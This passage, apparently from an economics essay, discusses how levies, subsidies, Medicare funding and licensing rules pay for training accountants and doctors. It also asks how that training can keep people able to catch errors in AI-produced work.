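The accounting firms used the levy to train accountants, through one of the largest apprenticeships at master's level. In January 2026 the government stopped funding new apprentices at that level who were over 21, with few exceptions, to free money for younger people. This removed a subsidy for training people who could later check AI's work, in the same year that those firms were hiring fewer graduates.

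Direct subsidies have a different weakness, because employers may use them for training they would have provided anyway. In the 2000s the British government ran pilot schemes that offered employers free or subsidised training for low-skilled staff and compensation for lost working time. Laura Abramovsky and colleagues compared areas with and without the schemes in a 2011 study and found no significant increase in training. Subsidies might change more decisions about professional trainees, because they cost far more to train, but the result is a good reason to pay only for training beyond what a firm already provides.

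American hospitals, a more encouraging example, have trained specialists on a large scale for decades. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, has helped pay for junior doctors' training since the 1960s, and federal support now exceeds $10 billion a year. In 1997 Congress capped the number of places Medicare would fund at most hospitals, yet the number of junior doctors kept growing. Hospitals evidently found many of them worth training without the extra money, probably because they do useful work. If AI took over much of that work, training might depend more on the subsidy than it does now.

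Licensing rules move the cost of training to the trainee or spread it across a whole profession, and a firm can't avoid them by hiring people trained elsewhere. They also keep people out. Most American states came to require 150 hours of university credit for a public accountant's licence, about a year more than a normal degree. The economist John Barrios found in a 2022 study that the rule reduced the number of new accountants without measurably improving their quality. Since 2025, many states have let candidates replace the extra year with another year of supervised work.

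Barrios' finding is evidence against requiring an extra year in the classroom, but not against licensing in general. English chartered accountants must complete at least 450 days of practical work as well as their exams, so firms that want qualified staff keep offering that work. But a day spent approving an agent's reconciliations may count the same as one spent doing them by hand. A licensing body that wants trainees to be able to catch AI errors later would have to specify what they do during those days, or add an exam in which they find errors in AI work without help from another AI. Such an exam would cost little compared with three years of training, and firms and regulators could use the results to judge whether the training was working.
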